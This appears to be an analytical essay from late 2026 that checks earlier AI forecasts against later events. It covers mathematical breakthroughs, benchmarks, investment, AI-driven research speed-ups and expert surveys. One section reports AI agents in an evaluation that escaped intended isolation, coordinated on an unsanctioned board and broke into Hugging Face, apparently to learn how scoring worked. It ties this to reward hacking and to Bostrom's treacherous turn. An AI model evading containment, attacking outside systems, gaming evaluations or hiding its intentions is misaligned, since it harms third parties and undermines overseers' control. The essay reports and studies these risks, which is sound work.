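In September 2026, an OpenAI system seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. AI systems' scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical questions, rose from 40% to 94% in the nine months to September 2026.

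Paid work is a better test of generality. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often judges found the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, reported a rate of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

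A system that fails at nearly six in ten of these jobs is not human-level AI, and the index covers only work that people can do at a computer. The result also supports the distinction between performance and competence that Brooks insisted on. We would expect a person who could settle a famous problem in mathematics to manage most freelance assignments, but we still can't expect the same of a machine. A new proof does differ from a photograph's caption, though, because nobody can produce a new proof by matching it to examples.

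In 2018 Gary Marcus suspected that deep learning was approaching a wall. He was wrong, though some of the faults he listed remain, above all that it is hard to say why a large network gave a particular answer. He later repeated the mistake. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted great progress in mathematics, and Todd quotes Marcus calling the forecast "pure fantasy".

Brooks warned that deployment would be slow. People have taken up chatbots far faster than his examples suggested, but workplaces have changed slowly, as he expected. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly review, says that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. By Todd's figures, people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and he found no large effect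 on employment or national income.

Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast as missed, along with Elon Musk's that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its tally of one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

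### Machines without drives

LeCun had argued that machines would lack dangerous drives because nobody had a reason to build such drives in. The counterargument, made by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, was that a capable planner would seek access and resources to achieve whatever goal it had.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

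Nobody had programmed the agents to seek access to another company's computers. They sought it as a means to something else, as Omohundro described. The incident also fits the reward hacking that Dario Amodei and his co-authors described in 2016. Companies train such agents by scoring them, so their attention to how scoring works could be a habit left over from training rather than part of a long-range plan. The agents were also being evaluated on hacking, so they were expected to hack, though not to hack outsiders.

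In LeCun's favor, METR did not find that the agents had a will to survive. He had also stressed that intelligence is different from autonomy, and OpenAI had given these agents a great deal of autonomy. But he had assumed that AI systems would lack bad motives without any effort from their designers, and that is no longer a safe assumption after the Hugging Face incident.

### The intelligence explosion

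In 2016 Toby Walsh wrote that speech recognisers had done nothing to improve deep learning, and Bengio said of self-improving machines that "it's not how AI is built these days". Neither remark describes AI development today, when AI writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. The dispute is now over how much this speeds up their work.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief now that Demis Hassabis had become chairman, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's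 *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements can both be true. In Bostrom's terms, the rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If AI doubles research effort while each improvement becomes twice as hard to find, AI is contributing a great deal but the rate of progress does not change. The October figures are the better evidence, because Kavukcuoglu was also promoting his company's products.

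The estimate for Anthropic is higher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this they calculate that AI sped up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They all now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI systems so good at research that it would rather keep them than the best human team.

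If the rate of progress doubled and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five. That would be dramatic, but it would not be an explosion, because Good's argument requires the rate to keep rising. Nobody has yet published a long enough series of measurements to show whether it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on automated research as mixed. It cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that the next few years would fit six years of progress into two, a tripling of the rate. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

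The old division between worried insiders and doubtful professors continues in a new form. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at the big laboratories. Laboratory staff can see unpublished results, but they also work for companies that benefit when investors expect such growth.

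François Chollet and Walsh were therefore right that self-improvement would begin without a sudden runaway. Their stronger claim, that bottlenecks would always prevent one, remains open. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to make growth level off eventually, in an S-curve, but write that the point at which they take hold "is unknown".

### The winter that did not come

LeCun and Ng had both raised the possibility of another AI winter. US private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024 and $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the summary of Stanford's index. The 2025 figure is almost 29 times the $10 billion that Sutskever had thought would cover all the hardware needed for AGI. In 2017 OpenAI relied almost entirely on donations. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

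That revenue is the main difference from the 1970s and 1980s, when funders paid for promised results and received little they could use. It does not guarantee that investors will get their money back. Shares tied to AI fell steeply in November 2026, as Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. A financial collapse could still cut research budgets, but unlike the earlier AI winters, it would come after the technology had worked.

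### What Bostrom did not expect

Bostrom made few claims about dates, so he has not been proved wrong about timing. His account of how advanced AI would be built and arrive has fared less well. It doesn't fit with AI learning human values from text, and there are other mismatches too.

He thought that the last missing piece might be software, in which case a great many copies of the first human-level program could run immediately. Instead, each advance has needed more hardware than the last, and the best systems have been expensive to run when new, so large numbers of copies come only later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold rate, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

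He also took seriously the possibility that one project would pull so far ahead that it could shape the future alone. Elon Musk and other rivals of Demis Hassabis founded OpenAI partly because they feared this. So far the leading projects have stayed close together. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems each produced an argument against the same well-known conjecture about the difficulty of computation.

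AI systems have also turned out to be surprisingly uneven. Bostrom measured a takeoff from human level to superintelligence, which assumed that a system would pass human level at a recognisable moment. Current systems are far better than nearly everyone at proving theorems but worse than an ordinary freelancer at most assignments, so there is no agreed point from which to measure a takeoff. LeCun's complaint in Montreal in 2015 that he did not know what "human-level" meant was a better objection than it seemed.

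The treacherous turn Bostrom feared, in which a system behaves well until nobody can stop it, is harder to judge. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, misbehaved early and left enough traces for METR to reconstruct what they did. Brooks had predicted that annoying machines would come long before dangerous ones, and so far he has been roughly right. Still, the absence of visible treachery is only weak evidence against Bostrom's fear, because a system hiding bad intentions would look the same as one without them.

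Ng, one of the sceptics, had said that nobody could work productively on the problem of superintelligence so early. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training a program by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Developers later used a version of it to turn language models into usable chatbots. Ng was wrong about that kind of work, but he was closer to the truth about more abstract proposals, such as systems that prove theorems about their own successors, because nobody builds AI that way.

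### Who changed position

The two most important changes of mind came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Hinton had told Bostrom in 2015 that he did not expect such AI before 2070. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but "Obviously, I no longer think that." He told the BBC that many copies of one digital system can share what each learns, as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

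Bengio described his own change of mind in a blog post that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries and now estimated "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". He also wrote about how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

Both men said a main reason was that they now expected the danger sooner. Bostrom's premises about goals had been in print for nine years, but they began to take his arguments seriously only when they stopped thinking of the danger as a problem for a distant future. That May they joined Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Sam Altman in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

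LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for deep learning, did not sign. He left Facebook's parent company at the end of 2025 to found a company building systems that learn how the physical world works, because he believes language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ng said in 2025 that AGI was overhyped. Brooks has kept his promise to score his own predictions every January, and in September 2025 he argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot learn to use their hands from video without a sense of touch.

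Chollet has moved further than the other critics. In 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five. This is compatible with his 2017 essay, which was about whether an intelligence explosion would follow AGI.

Oren Etzioni's best-known claim, made in 2018, was that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, including jobs and fraud, but support for one was not a fringe position among these researchers.

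### Surveys since 2017

Researchers have repeated the 2016 survey several times with nearly the same questions. The table gives the combined forecasts for a 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) and of full automation of labour (all jobs).

| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Not included here |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
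| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to mean much. *2022 AI expert survey results* gave a preliminary date of 2059, later revised to 2060. The 2023 figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

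The date researchers forecast for AGI hardly changed over six years that included AlphaGo Zero and the first large language models. It then moved 13 years closer in a single year. The theory of how to build AGI had changed little between the two surveys, but ChatGPT had come out and was widely used. Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. ChatGPT partly served as one by making it respectable to express alarm, but it did not settle how near AGI was.

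The old inconsistency survived as well. In 2023 researchers still put the automation of all jobs 69 years after the automation of all tasks.

Opinion about the danger has been much steadier. The median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in 2016, and 5% or 10% in 2023, depending on the version of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to reply. Only about 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, but 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is good evidence that the sample was not dominated by activists, but also means that many of the answers were first impressions.

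The newest detailed forecasts come from a standing panel of experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the panel's first months, the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but this seems to have happened about a year later.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts expected the system in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers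 imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

These dates are not comparable with the earlier ones, which were for HLMI, because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. They are still surprisingly late for a less demanding machine. The same experts have a record of cautious forecasts. Their median forecast was that at the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours 80% of the time. METR had already measured 3.1 hours at that success rate before the survey closed.

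Todd scored a year and a half of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. He says he underestimated it too. The forecasts covered a period of unusually fast progress, and someone scoring Sutskever's list in 2021 would have reached the opposite conclusion about the optimists.

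### How AGI became an accepted goal

Genewein and colleagues write that "over the last decade" building human-level AI has gone from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Their report illustrates the change. Its authors include Legg, his former supervisor Marcus Hutter, and Allan Dafoe, who helped run the 2016 survey. It describes the far end of AI progress using the theory behind Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which was a marginal curiosity in the field in 2007.

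Genewein and colleagues attribute the change mostly to results. Over ten years, computing power and spending grew steadily, algorithms improved, and a goal that had seemed absurd began to seem possible. They work for a company pursuing that goal, so an outside account is useful.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a very different account. He argues that AGI attracted money and political attention without a clear definition or proof that anyone could build it. He calls this "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Ordinary hype collapses when a product promised soon disappoints, but nobody can check a promise with no date, and each new uncertainty gives investors another reason to keep paying. He says venture capital drives this hype because it makes its money by betting on things that do not exist yet, and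 that warnings of extinction add to it by presenting company founders as the people who must lead humanity to safety.

The documents from 2015 to 2017 support part of this. Sutskever gave his most confident dates in a request for more hardware, and Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding so that OpenAI would not look hopeless. Altman used the danger of AI as a reason to build it. The definition of the goal has also been conveniently flexible, since Legg now distinguishes a "minimal" AGI from the full kind.

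Other parts of the argument fit the evidence badly. Belsunces Gonçalves presents AGI's promoters as rejecting democratic regulation, yet Altman and Musk both asked governments for it early on. DeepMind's founders chose AGI as their goal in 2010, when it was more likely to put investors off than attract them. The claim that nobody can verify the promises is also too strong. Sutskever, Legg and hundreds of survey respondents gave dates for specific achievements. Some of the boldest predictions, especially about mathematics, came true later than the optimists had said but decades earlier than the field had expected.
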